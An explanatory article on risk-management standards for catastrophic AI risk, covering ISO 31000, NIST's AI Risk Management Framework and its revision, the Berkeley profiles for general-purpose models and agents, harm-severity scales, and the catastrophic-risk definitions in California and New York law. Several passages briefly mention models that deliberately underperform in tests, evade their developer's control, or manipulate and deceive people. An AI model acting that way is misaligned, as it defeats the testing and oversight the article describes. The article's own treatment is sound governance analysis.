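# Risk-management standards for catastrophic AI risk

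## What risk-management standards are and how they came to cover AI

Risk-management standards are published documents that describe how an organisation should find, judge, reduce and report the risks of its work. Hospitals, banks and engineering firms use them. Since 2021, governments and standards bodies have been extending them to artificial intelligence (AI). A smaller group of researchers wants the standards to cover catastrophic risk too, meaning the possibility of very severe harm to a whole society. For example, a single AI model that many hospitals, power grids and banks rely on could fail in all of them at once.

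A standard is a document of agreed requirements or guidance. It becomes binding only when a law, a contract or a court makes it so. While a standard for plug sockets specifies the dimensions of an object, a risk-management standard specifies a way of working, so two firms can follow it and still reach opposite decisions about the same product.

### Who writes standards, and what a certificate means

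The best-known source of risk-management standards is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a worldwide federation of national standards bodies. Its technical committees draft the standards, and its risk-management committee drafted *ISO 31000*, the general standard in the field (ISO, 2018). At least 75% of the national bodies that vote must approve a standard before ISO publishes it, according to the 2009 edition of *ISO 31000*. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology, publishes computing standards jointly with ISO, so AI standards usually carry the prefix "ISO/IEC". Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting standards to support the European Union's AI Act.

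Professional and industry groups also write standards or adopt existing ones for national use. The engineers' association IEEE has one on assessing how AI systems affect people. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2018) approved ISO 31000 as a US national standard, with the American Society of Safety Professionals as its secretariat.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a non-regulatory agency within the Department of Commerce (Goodwin Procter, 2026, *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance*), so it cannot license or fine anyone. It develops guidance through public drafts, workshops and comments, and companies choose whether to use it.

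Some standards contain requirements and others only guidance. ISO's drafting rules use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An outside auditor can check whether an organisation meets the requirements and issue a certificate, as happens with ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. ISO 31000 consists of guidelines, and ISO (2018) states that organisations cannot use it for certification, though they can compare their own practice with it. NIST's AI guidance is also voluntary, but insurers or courts could still treat it as a measure of due care.

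### The risk-management cycle

ISO 31000 defines risk unusually broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad. People who work on safety usually mean something narrower, which is what harm could happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The risk-management cycle is the same under either definition. A nursery that cooks lunch for thirty children, one of whom has a severe peanut allergy, can serve as an example.

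The manager begins with scope, context and criteria. She decides to cover all food that children eat on the premises, including whatever parents bring in. She also writes down her risk criteria, which define the risks she will accept. She will tolerate an occasional upset stomach but not any realistic chance of a severe allergic reaction. ISO places this step before the assessment, which helps because someone who already knows what the fixes cost will be tempted to set the limit where they are cheap.

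The next step is identification. The hazard, or potential source of harm, is peanut protein, and the manager lists the ways it could reach the child. A supplier might change a biscuit recipe. A cook might use the same knife on two sandwiches. Parents send in birthday cakes, and the relief cook who comes on Fridays has never met the child.

In the analysis, she asks how likely each route is, how severe the result would be, and how well existing controls work. A control is any measure that changes a risk. She can express likelihood in words or numbers. The knife route looks unlikely because the knife goes through a dishwasher after each use. The cake route looks more likely, since cakes arrive about twenty times a year and nobody reads the labels. ISO warns that controls, such as a dishwasher on its short cycle, may not have the effect people assume.

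Evaluation means comparing those findings with the criteria. *ISO 31000*, a college textbook chapter from eCampusOntario, describes it as applying the criteria to determine a risk's scale, significance and priority. Here the risks from the cakes and the relief cook don't meet the criteria, while the risk from the knife does.

The manager then treats the risk. She bans home-made cakes, which removes one route to an allergic reaction. She puts the child's photograph on the kitchen door, which makes a mistake less likely, and trains the staff to use an adrenaline pen, which makes a mistake less deadly. Insurance would share the financial loss but would not protect the child. Somebody could still misread a label, and she has to check this residual risk against the criteria again.

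Monitoring and review keep the process going. She checks the labels every month and reopens the assessment when the supplier changes or a new child enrols. Throughout, she consults parents and staff and keeps a written record.

Doctors know what peanuts do to an allergic child, and the nursery manager can count the cakes. Much of the difficulty with AI comes from having no equivalent of either the medical knowledge or the count.

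Three further documents from ISO and IEC recur in discussions of AI risk:

- ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, is guidance that adapts the ISO 31000 approach to organisations that develop or use AI.
- ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, contains requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes through which an organisation runs its AI work, and auditors can certify against it.
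- ISO/IEC Guide 51 is for the people who write standards: it explains how to build safety into them and defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable.

### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce an AI framework. NIST asked for public input in July 2021, issued a concept paper that December, released two drafts in 2022 and published the final *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) on 26 January 2023. According to NIST's resource-centre page for the framework, more than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months.

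NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has two parts. The first covers what AI risk is and what makes a system trustworthy, with safety as one of seven characteristics alongside others such as privacy and fairness. The second contains the Core, which consists of four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each function is divided into categories and subcategories that describe outcomes. Govern has six categories and 19 subcategories, one of which is that executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about AI risk. An online Playbook suggests actions for reaching the outcomes. Profiles adapt the framework to one technology or sector, and NIST published a profile for generative AI in July 2024.

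The functions closely resemble the ISO steps. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) cites ISO 31000's clause on risk identification in its definition of Map and the clause on risk analysis under Measure. Schuett and Anderljung (2022) also found the core process very similar to ISO 31000's. They made the comparison in *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research non-profit. The functions and steps correspond roughly as follows.

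| ISO 31000 | At the nursery | AI RMF function |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership, roles and resources | The manager names who answers for food safety | Govern |
| Scope, context and criteria | All food on site; no realistic chance of a severe reaction | Map, with Govern setting policy |
| Identification | List the routes by which peanut could reach the child | Map |
| Analysis | Judge likelihood, severity and existing controls | Measure |
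| Evaluation | Compare each route with the criteria | Manage |
| Treatment | Ban home-made cakes, train staff | Manage |
| Monitoring and review | Check labels monthly, reassess after changes | Govern plans it; Measure and Manage carry it out |

The fit is looser than it looks in a table. NIST allows users to carry out the functions in almost any order once a governance structure exists, and to apply only some of the subcategories. It also expects them to make a first decision early, after Map, on whether to build or deploy the system at all.

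The larger difference is that evaluation has no function of its own. Users record their risk tolerance under Map and make their decisions under Manage, but NIST does not prescribe what the tolerance should be. Where no sector rule exists, organisations "should define reasonable risk tolerance" for themselves. A nursery manager can do that with help from the child's parents and doctor. But when the harm could extend to a whole society, the organisation that sets the limit also profits from the product, and most of the people at risk have no say in what it is.

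### Why catastrophic risk was hard to turn into guidance

NIST raised the subject early, in the 2021 concept paper, where it named effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact" as a challenge specific to managing AI risk. It called for attention to the combined risk from such effects and to alignment, which means making sure increasingly powerful systems act as people intend. It also said it aimed to produce actionable guidance that a broad range of organisations could adopt.

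Those two goals conflict. NIST was writing for organisations of every size in every sector, and it had committed to voluntary, cost-effective and non-prescriptive guidance. Only a handful of companies build models that could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe. No single set of instructions could be detailed enough for those companies and also useful to a retailer with a customer-service chatbot.

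The first full draft, published in March 2022, no longer contained the passage. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, asked NIST to put it back, and so did Schuett and Anderljung a day later. Both groups pointed out that NIST's 2012 guide to assessing information-security risk already includes a rating for "catastrophic" effects on individuals, organisations or the nation. NIST had the word but lacked steps that a developer could carry out and somebody else could check.

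The finished framework has one sentence on the matter that is demanding if read literally. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) states that when an AI system presents unacceptable risk, such as when catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop "in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". But the passage offers no test for whether a catastrophic risk is present and no measure of "sufficiently", so a developer who doubts that the danger is real can comply without changing anything.

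NIST explains why it went no further. The same chapter lists obstacles to measurement that would stop the cycle at the analysis step. Experts do not agree on reliable metrics, laboratory results may differ from behaviour in the world, some risks stay latent and grow as systems change, and the systems themselves are often opaque. NIST warns that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. It also concedes that, while questions of tolerance remain unresolved, there may be settings where a risk-management framework is "not yet readily applicable". Catastrophic AI risk is especially hard to measure, and how much of it to tolerate is especially unsettled.

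In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues judged that NIST had so far done more to identify large-scale and catastrophic risks as challenges than to give detailed guidance on them. They assumed that NIST might lack the resources to write that guidance, and offered their own, the Berkeley guidance.

AI companies have meanwhile published their own policies, called frontier safety frameworks, for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. For example, xAI's framework (2025) covers the risks of malicious use and loss of control, and outlines thresholds and procedures for managing them.

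### Where the revision stands

NIST planned a formal review of the AI RMF by 2028, but the White House prompted an earlier revision. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to a notice on the online copy of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). Workforce diversity has its own category under the Govern function, so the revision affects the framework's Core. The plan does not name the sentence on catastrophic risk for removal.

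Companies that had built their procedures around the framework were uneasy about changes to it. In February 2026, the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations wrote to the Commerce Department, which was preparing what they called "targeted modifications". They asked the department to keep the framework's core structure and functions (*ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

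In June 2026 the main web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* described version 1.0 as "being revised", and in August a notice on the online text still described a new version as "in progress". NIST has released narrower work during the revision. In April it published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, and in November it opened a draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use in place of AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), so the draft is still about AI.

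As of early December 2026, NIST had not released a revised framework, and the January 2023 version remained current. Under NIST's numbering scheme, the next version would be 1.1 if the revision is minor and 2.0 if it is major.

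## What makes guidance actionable for developers and deployers

NIST wanted its AI guidance to be "actionable" but did not define the word. Barrett and colleagues needed a definition because they were drafting text they hoped NIST would put directly into its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). Their 2022 paper, revised in February 2023 after the framework came out, lists ten criteria. Their rule was to recommend guidance for AI RMF 1.0 only if the draft met all ten, and to list everything else for later.

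### The ten criteria

Some of the criteria concern the people who carry out the guidance. It must be clear, easy to use and affordable, and it must work at each key stage of an AI system's life, from design and testing to retirement. It must also fit enterprise risk management, the process by which a large organisation tracks all its risks together. A company with such a process usually has a risk register, which is a list of risks and who is responsible for each. If an AI risk can be added to the register, senior people who control budgets will usually see it.

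Other criteria concern whether institutions will accept the guidance. Barrett and colleagues wanted it to rest on existing practice and on sources that a body such as the US National Academies would approve in a review. They compared their drafts with NIST's cybersecurity and privacy documents, ISO 31000, the draft EU AI Act and several other texts. As a result, they borrowed much of the paper's content. Its scale for rating harm, for instance, closely follows the one in NIST's 2012 guide to information-security risk, so a compliance officer who knows the old scale can quickly start using the new one.

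Each piece of guidance also had to be small enough to draft and review quickly, and it had to help NIST fulfil its mandate from Congress. It had to be modular, so that NIST could reject one idea and keep the rest, and it had to stay safe to use for about ten years. That figure was based on an assumed ten-year cycle of updates and adoption, although NIST had revised its Cybersecurity Framework after four years and ISO typically reviews its standards every five.

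The tenth criterion is that guidance be "measurable or at least documentable", which matters more for catastrophic risk than any of the others.

To apply the criteria, the group sent drafts to reviewers and test users with a short online form. Its questions included whether the guidance was clear enough to use and whether it amounted to a "minimum viable product". The paper reproduces the questions but gives no tally of the answers, so outsiders cannot tell how the drafts did. The group's rule implies that the published guidance met all ten criteria, but the group wrote only that it seemed to meet "many key criteria".

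### Why a record can stand in for a number

In its concept paper, NIST asked for measures that indicate trustworthiness in "meaningful, actionable, and testable ways". Barrett and colleagues took this to mean that someone else can check the result, such as a programmer running an automated test or an auditor reading a file. The result need not be a number. Where possible, they wanted users to measure risk directly, by estimating how likely an event is and how bad it would be. Where that is not yet possible, they wanted the organisation to record that it had followed a specific practice, in enough detail for someone else to verify it.

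Suppose a standard required a developer to estimate the chance that its model will help somebody disable a regional power grid next year. There are no past cases to count, and two competent analysts could differ by a factor of a thousand, so the developer would have to invent a figure or leave the risk out. The standard could instead require the developer to record which tests it ran, on which version of the model, who ran them and for how long, what they found, and who read the results before release. An auditor can check each entry without knowing the probability.

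The same thinking lies behind one of the paper's firmer instructions, not to ignore a scenario merely because its likelihood or severity cannot yet be measured. Industry had asked for something similar when the US Chamber of Commerce told NIST that the framework should offer reasonable steps for risks that nobody can measure, provided the steps did not limit innovation.

A record shows that work took place, but not that it was done well. A company could run a weak test, document it thoroughly and pass the audit. The record still allows someone to ask why, for example, the testers had only two days. After an accident, investigators can also use it to find the assumption that was wrong, which they could not do if the judgement had never been written down.

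### From a principle to an instruction

The instruction "consider catastrophic risks" fails most of the ten criteria. A manager can comply by thinking about the risks for a moment, and nobody can later show that she didn't.

Take an imaginary developer that sells access to a language model. Forty hospital groups and a dozen electricity companies have built tools on it, and a new version is due in mid-March. Barrett and colleagues narrow the question for this developer. One of the factors they tell users to look for is a correlated robustness failure, in which one model goes wrong in the same way in many critical places at once. They also give a rule on timing: assess risks at each stage of the system's life, then return to them at major milestones or at least once a year, whichever comes first. With those pieces, the company could write an instruction such as this:

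- **Owner:** The head of risk lists every critical sector in which customers use the model. For each one, she describes what would happen if the new version made the same error everywhere on the same day.
- **Date:** She finishes by 1 March, two weeks before the release decision. She repeats the exercise within twelve months, or sooner if monitoring shows that a safeguard is not working.
- **Record:** She enters each scenario in the risk register with a severity rating. Where she cannot estimate the likelihood, she writes "not yet measurable" and explains why.
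- **Check:** Internal audit compares her list with the customer accounts before the release committee meets.

The auditor needs no opinion about AI to notice that a water company signed up in January and is missing from the list.

The company had to supply much of this itself. The paper provides the question, the timing rule and the severity scale, and for some tasks it names the teams that should take part. It does not name an accountable person or require an audit before release. Many of its sentences also begin with "consider" or end with "as appropriate", because it is meant for every kind of organisation that might use NIST's framework. A company can therefore adopt the wording and still do very little.

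### What was ready in 2022 and what had to wait

The guidance that Barrett and colleagues thought ready for AI RMF 1.0 has four blocks, roughly in the order a project would need them. The first covers identifying uses and misuses beyond the one the designer intended. The second widens ordinary risk assessments to include harm to society, with a scale for rating its severity.

The third block covers human rights because, the paper argues, some large-scale harms build up from many individual ones, and catastrophes often fall hardest on disadvantaged people. Human rights also met the paper's criteria because governments have spent decades negotiating the definitions and many companies already carry out human-rights impact assessments. The block turns articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions. Under Article 12, on privacy, a team asks how somebody could use the system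 for surveillance. Under Articles 23 and 25, it asks how the system could affect people's work and standard of living. The organisation then acts on what it finds, tracks whether the action worked and gives people a way to complain.

The last block is about reporting risk factors and incidents to users and others, while leaving out details that would help an attacker.

The list for later contained subjects considered critical but not yet ready. It included a fuller set of governance mechanisms, including independent audits and whistleblower protection. It also included ways to measure whether a system's goals match its designers' intentions, how general its abilities are, and how far it could improve itself. The highest priority on it was a separate profile for the most capable general-purpose models.

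The criteria favoured guidance that was small, quick to write and based on established practice, so the questions closest to catastrophe were the most likely to be deferred. The 2022 guidance includes badly specified goals and self-improvement as factors to look out for, but leaves methods for measuring them for later. This was consistent with the criteria, since nobody can act on an instruction to measure something they don't know how to measure. It also meant that the finished part was largely conventional risk assessment with a wider scope.

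The proposed profile addressed NIST's difficulty in writing one set of guidance for everyone. Barrett and colleagues sorted AI systems into a few large general-purpose models, the products built on them, and many small, narrow systems. Developers of the large models would bear most of the burden of the new profile. People building products on those models would use a few parts, and everyone else could ignore it. Barrett and colleagues added in a footnote that they might draft some of the missing guidance themselves.

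### The Berkeley Profile and its nine minimum steps

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) goes through NIST's framework subcategory by subcategory and adds advice for developers of large models. Developers train foundation models on broad data, and others can adapt them to many tasks. The first version of the profile came out in November 2023, and version 1.1 followed in January 2025. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023) reported that more than 100 people from industry, government, universities and civil society had contributed to the first version.

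A developer facing dozens of subcategories needs to know where to start, so the Profile marks nine steps as the minimum. The codes in the table refer to AI RMF subcategories. The right-hand column, which is not from the Profile, illustrates how someone could check each step.

| Minimum step | AI RMF subcategory | A record that an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the other eight steps up to date before each major decision to proceed | Manage 1.1 | Dated checklist attached to the decision |
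| Take on the tasks that the organisation has the information or ability to do | Govern 2.1 | List of tasks with names |
| Set thresholds for unacceptable risk | Map 1.5 | Board minute that predates the test results |
| Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and impacts | Map 1.1 | List of cases, with who attended the sessions |
| Identify whether the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm | Map 5.1 | Written scenarios with ratings |
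| Have testers attack and probe the model | Measure 1.1 | Test report naming the model version |
| Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet | Measure 1.1 and 3.2 | Risk register |
| Put safeguards in place throughout the model's life | Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4 | Evidence that each safeguard was on and working |
| Report risk factors inside and outside the organisation | Govern 4.2 | Published model documentation |

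The step at the top gives the others some force because Barrett and colleagues tie it to major stages and investments, such as the decision to pay for a large training run, which somebody with authority has to approve anyway. They also recommend that developers document which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they did, since an auditor can learn a lot from the rejected options.

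The step on thresholds leaves the hardest part, choosing the limit, to the developer, as NIST's framework does.

### Testing the Profile on released models

For the first version of the Profile, Barrett and colleagues applied the guidance to four models already on the market: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They rated how far each developer had fulfilled each step as high, medium or low, and used "unclear" when they could not find enough information. They explained every rating in an appendix.

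The testers acknowledged that their test was limited because they were outsiders who relied entirely on public information and applied the guidance after the models were finished. A developer would use it during development.

Relying on public information was a serious handicap in 2023. That October, Fortune's *Major AI models flunk transparency test* (2023) reported the results of a Stanford transparency index that covered the same four models. Llama 2 had the highest score in the index, with 54 out of 100. GPT-4 scored 48, PaLM 2 scored 40 and Claude 2 scored 36. With so little published, a poor rating on one of the nine steps could mean that the developer had skipped the step, or that it had done the work but not disclosed it.

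The retrospective test showed that outsiders can apply the Profile's steps to real models and give reasons for their ratings. It could not show whether a team would find the Profile usable during a training run, or whether using it would change any decision. Finding out would require a developer to follow the Profile during development and let someone else read the resulting documentation. For version 1.1, the group repeated the test on newer models and published it as a separate document.

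Two years after the first version of the Profile, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that even the best-performing companies still lacked concrete safeguards, independent oversight and credible long-term strategies for managing risk. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, used its own criteria, so the index does not measure how many companies follow the Profile. It does suggest that usable instructions had not been enough to get companies to put these measures in place.

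### Who does what

Each instruction needs someone responsible for carrying it out, and with AI that person could work at any of several companies. Often one firm trains a model, another builds a product on it, and a third deploys the product.

In their 2022 paper, Barrett and colleagues proposed that each organisation be responsible for the tasks on which it has substantially more information and ability than the others. By 2025 they had widened the rule. Under version 1.1 of the Profile, an organisation is also responsible if it has, or "reasonably" believes it might have, enough information or ability to do something constructive, or the opportunity to develop that ability. This makes it harder for a developer to argue, as it could under the 2022 wording, that somebody else was better placed or that it had never checked whether it could help. However, two organisations can now be responsible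 for the same task, and each may assume that the other is doing it.

Barrett and colleagues give product builders and deployers a single list of duties. As an example, the table divides this list between a software firm and a hospital that uses AI to draft discharge letters.

| Organisation | Main duties | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Run tests that need access to the model or its training data; foresee misuse and take precautions; pass on what builders and auditors need to know | Tests how often the model gets drug doses wrong and tells the software firm |
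| Downstream builder | Define the intended use; use the developer's information and ask for more; test again after substantial changes | Trains the model further on old letters, then repeats the dose tests |
| Deployer | Manage risk in the actual setting; report serious faults back up the chain | Decides which wards use the tool, has a doctor check each letter and reports wrong doses |

The paper notes that further training often gives a model abilities the original lacked, so it asks builders who make substantial changes to consider the guidance for developers as well as their own. A developer that lets people download its model also permanently gives up some control, because it can no longer shut down the systems that others build with it.

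Aviation divides the work in much the same way. The manufacturer knows how the wing behaves under load, and it supplies the flight manual and maintenance instructions. The airline knows its routes, its crews and which of its aircraft have flown through hail, and it trains the pilots and keeps the aircraft fit to fly. The maker of an infusion pump likewise tests the device and writes the instructions, while the hospital trains the nurses. If a patient dies and the pump may have contributed, a US hospital must report the death to both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration.

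But those industries have two advantages that AI lacks. Because the pump has a stated purpose, its maker knows what to test, and the hospital knows when it is using the pump outside the instructions. A general-purpose model has no such stated purpose, so its developer has to anticipate uses it never planned, and the hospital has no list of approved uses to rely on.

Aviation's other advantage is control over changes. An aircraft manufacturer needs a regulator's approval for a major design change, and the airline keeps a record of the modifications to each aircraft. An AI deployer can be using a different model the day after it finishes its risk assessment. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes this problem for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with some independence. An agent's risks change when the developer updates the underlying model, when the agent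 gains new tools, or when its login credentials change. Anyone who relies on a bank's agent has to trust the bank's account of it. Although banks are used to detailed supervision, the model risk guidance that US banking agencies issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI.

The Berkeley group launched a separate profile for agents in February 2026 (Bay Area Science, *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile*, 2026). It divides the duties more finely, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). Model developers build in defences for planning and tool use. Vendors assess security and disclose the risks in how the agent works. Companies that buy agents write safeguards into their contracts and require the seller to state how autonomous the agent is, on a scale from L0, where a person controls it directly, to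 L5, where the user only observes. Agents at the top two levels need an emergency shutdown, full activity logs and permissions tied to people's roles.

The scale is actionable because a purchasing manager can put "no higher than L3" into a contract and a lawyer can enforce it. The duties of end users, who are supposed to give clear objectives, review requests for approval and act as auditors, look less actionable. PPC Land also reports the profile's warning that agents may do more work, and do it faster, than people can review. An employee who receives two hundred approval requests in a morning will probably stop reading them.

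### Whether detailed guidance can stay current

Ten years is a long time for guidance in this field to stay current. The 2022 paper gave GPT-3 and PaLM as examples of cutting-edge AI. Version 1.1 of the Profile, published in January 2025, refers repeatedly to Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, which the White House revoked on the 20th of that month. In that version, Barrett and colleagues wrote that they did not yet know enough about agents to give much actionable guidance, and advised developers to be very cautious. Thirteen months later, the group had written 67 pages about agents.

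General guidance can avoid this problem, but it leaves readers to work out the details. For example, *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) notes that organisations using NIST's profile for generative AI still have to design their own register of agents, limits on what agents may do while running, and procedure for withdrawing an agent's access.

In 2022, Barrett and colleagues wanted guidance as detailed as that of the Open Web Application Security Project, which takes web developers through the ways people might abuse an application. They recognised that so much detail for one industry could make the guidance unusable in others, and said they were aiming for a balance between detail and usability across industries.

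The Profile separates lasting guidance from material that will go out of date sooner. Its nine steps are short and mostly independent of any particular technology. The detailed entries beneath them cover things that change faster, such as tests, tools and laws. Annual updates to these entries were planned, and the Profile advises readers to replace any specific guidance that has become obsolete with a current equivalent.

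The wording of the steps barely changed between 2023 and 2025. Most of the revisions in version 1.1 added resources or described new risks, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests. The steps have lasted so far partly because they are vague. An instruction to set a threshold cannot go out of date if it doesn't specify the threshold. Leading AI developers employ people who follow the research and can replace an obsolete test with a current one, but a hospital may not.

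Annual updates also need people and money. Two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, supported the Profile. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* called version 1.1 the "first annual update", which came fourteen months after the original. The group published its profile for agents in 2026, but no new version of the general-purpose Profile appears to have followed.

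## What counts as a catastrophic consequence

One of the Berkeley Profile's nine minimum steps is to identify whether a model could cause severe or catastrophic harm. To do this, a developer must know which harms qualify. Some documents describe a catastrophe in words, while others set a numerical threshold, such as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured.

A qualitative definition can cover harms that its drafters never thought of, but two careful assessors may disagree about whether it covers a given event. A numerical threshold settles many of those disagreements, but it leaves out harms that nobody knows how to count. It also makes small differences decisive. If the threshold is more than 50 victims, an accident with 50 falls outside the definition and one with 51 may fall inside.

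### NIST's five-level scale

The Berkeley group borrowed its scale from computer security. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) has five levels of impact, each with a range of scores for organisations that prefer numbers.

| Rating | Score | What the event could do |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 96–100 | Have several severe or catastrophic effects |
| High | 80–95 | Have one severe or catastrophic effect, such as stopping a main function of the organisation, major damage to its assets, major financial loss, death or life-threatening injury |
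| Moderate | 21–79 | Make main functions much less effective, or cause significant damage, loss or injury that threatens nobody's life |
| Low | 5–20 | Make main functions noticeably less effective, or cause minor damage, loss or injury |
| Very low | 0–4 | Have a negligible effect |

NIST wrote this scale for organisations that depend on computers, so its top ratings cover harms of very different sizes. An event rates "high" if it has a severe effect on the organisation, individuals, other organisations "or the Nation". A chain of dental clinics that loses $5 million, a major sum for a firm of its size, rates "high", and so could a country that loses its electricity for a month. "Very high" requires more than one severe effect, so the scale, read literally, could rate the clinics above the country if the chain also had to close.

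Adding likelihood makes the problem worse. NIST's lowest likelihood band for accidents covers anything that happens less than once in ten years, so a once-in-eleven-years event shares it with a once-in-ten-thousand-years event. NIST's tables rate the overall risk of a national disaster in that band as "moderate", even if the disaster would certainly do "very high" harm if it happened. An outage that happens twice a year and always does "moderate" harm gets the same rating. NIST presents the tables as a starting point for organisations to adapt, and anyone using them for catastrophic risk would need to adapt them.

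### The factors that Barrett and colleagues added

In their 2022 paper, Barrett and colleagues replaced "the Nation" with "Nation or society as a whole", and under "high" they listed factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society:

- one model failing in the same way across several critical sectors, such as power and health care
- other systemic effects, which build up or combine across a society
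- correlated bias, where a model disadvantages the same people in a very large number of separate decisions
- many high-impact uses or misuses beyond the intended one
- recursive improvement, where an AI system helps to write better versions of cutting-edge AI
- mis-specified goals, where a system pursues a measure that only roughly matches what people want, like a social-media feed that maximises attention by showing extremist posts

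Most of these factors are features of a system rather than consequences. The ability to improve AI code, for example, is not itself a harm. The factors help evaluators decide which systems to examine, but they don't measure how severe any harm is. They also do little to distinguish frontier models from one another, because every general-purpose model has many uses its developer never intended.

In version 1.1 of their Profile, Barrett and colleagues list some factors that are closer to outcomes, including damage to societal trust or democratic processes, loss of understanding and control of a system in the real world, and a model's ability to manipulate or deceive people in harmful ways.

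### Estimating deaths and life-years

To address the crowding at the top of the scale, Barrett and colleagues suggest in their 2022 paper that, for the most capable general-purpose models, assessors choose a rating and then also consider estimating how many people could die or how many quality-adjusted life-years could be lost. A quality-adjusted life-year is a year of life in full health, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one.

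Suppose a developer has rated two misuse scenarios "high", then estimates that one could kill 200 people and the other 2 million. Even if both estimates were wrong by a factor of ten, the second scenario would still be far worse. According to the paper, the benefit of the method is that it can show which scenarios are orders of magnitude worse than others.

Life-years also make it possible to compare deaths with illness. If 1,000 people die and each loses 40 years of healthy life, the loss is 40,000 life-years. If 200,000 people lose a fifth of their health for one year, the loss is also 40,000.

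Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates have limitations, especially for rare or novel events, where analysts often rely on expert judgement. Measuring harm in life-years is also a limitation, because a rigged election may cause no loss of life-years.

### How small or hidden harms become large

Rating events one at a time can miss a harm that grows. Barrett and colleagues describe five ways this happens, which they took from Mallah and the Future of Life Institute. The table gives illustrative examples.

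| Type of systemic risk | How the harm becomes large | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated | Small harms add up over time | A tutoring system leaves each year's pupils slightly worse at checking facts |
| Accrued | A small chance each year becomes a substantial one over many years | A model has a 1% chance each year of helping someone carry out a mass poisoning |
| Correlated | Many users or copies of a system act alike | Thousands of trading agents built on one model sell at the same moment |
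| Latent | The harm appears only when conditions, uses or abilities change | A hospital triage model works well until a new disease arrives |
| Compounding | The harm appears only in combination with another problem | A model gives bad advice about a chemical leak while the emergency phone line is down |

The types overlap. The same paper mentions adversarial risk as well, where someone searches for the inputs that make a system fail.

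The accrued type is easy to calculate. If the chance of a disaster is 1% a year, the chance of getting through one year without a disaster is 99%, and the chance of getting through ten is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore about 9.6% over ten years and about 39% over fifty. This assumes that the yearly chance stays the same and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. Neither assumption is safe for a technology that changes with every release, but the calculation shows why an assessment that covers only the next twelve months can be misleading. Barrett and colleagues tell assessors to ask whether their answers would change over a longer period.

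The same calculation applies across companies. If ten developers each run an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe this year, the public faces a 9.6% risk of at least one, even though each developer can truthfully call its own risk small.

Correlated failures can be even harder to notice because they do not show up in averages. If ten hospitals each use different software that fails on one day in a hundred, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on a given day is one in a hundred billion billion. If the hospitals switch to a single shared model with the same failure rate, each has as many bad days as before, but all ten now fail on the same days. Testing the model's accuracy at one hospital would not reveal the difference.

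### Catastrophic risk in California and New York law

California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, takes the numerical approach. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, contains the definition. A catastrophic risk must meet all of these conditions:

- It is a "foreseeable and material risk" from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
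- The developer's activity will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.
- The harm arises "from a single incident".
- In that incident the model does at least one of three things. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

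The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in substantially similar form without a foundation model, and from lawful federal government activity. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. Property can be intangible, but a fall in share value does not count.

New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition. State Senate bill S8828 replaced the Act's original text and repeats California's conditions and exclusions, including the one for shares. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

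The threshold of 50 victims was a political choice. An early California State Assembly committee analysis described a draft of SB 53 with a threshold of more than 100 people, and a later Assembly analysis described one of more than 50. The law requires the state to review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, but it does not schedule a review of the victim threshold or the billion-dollar threshold.

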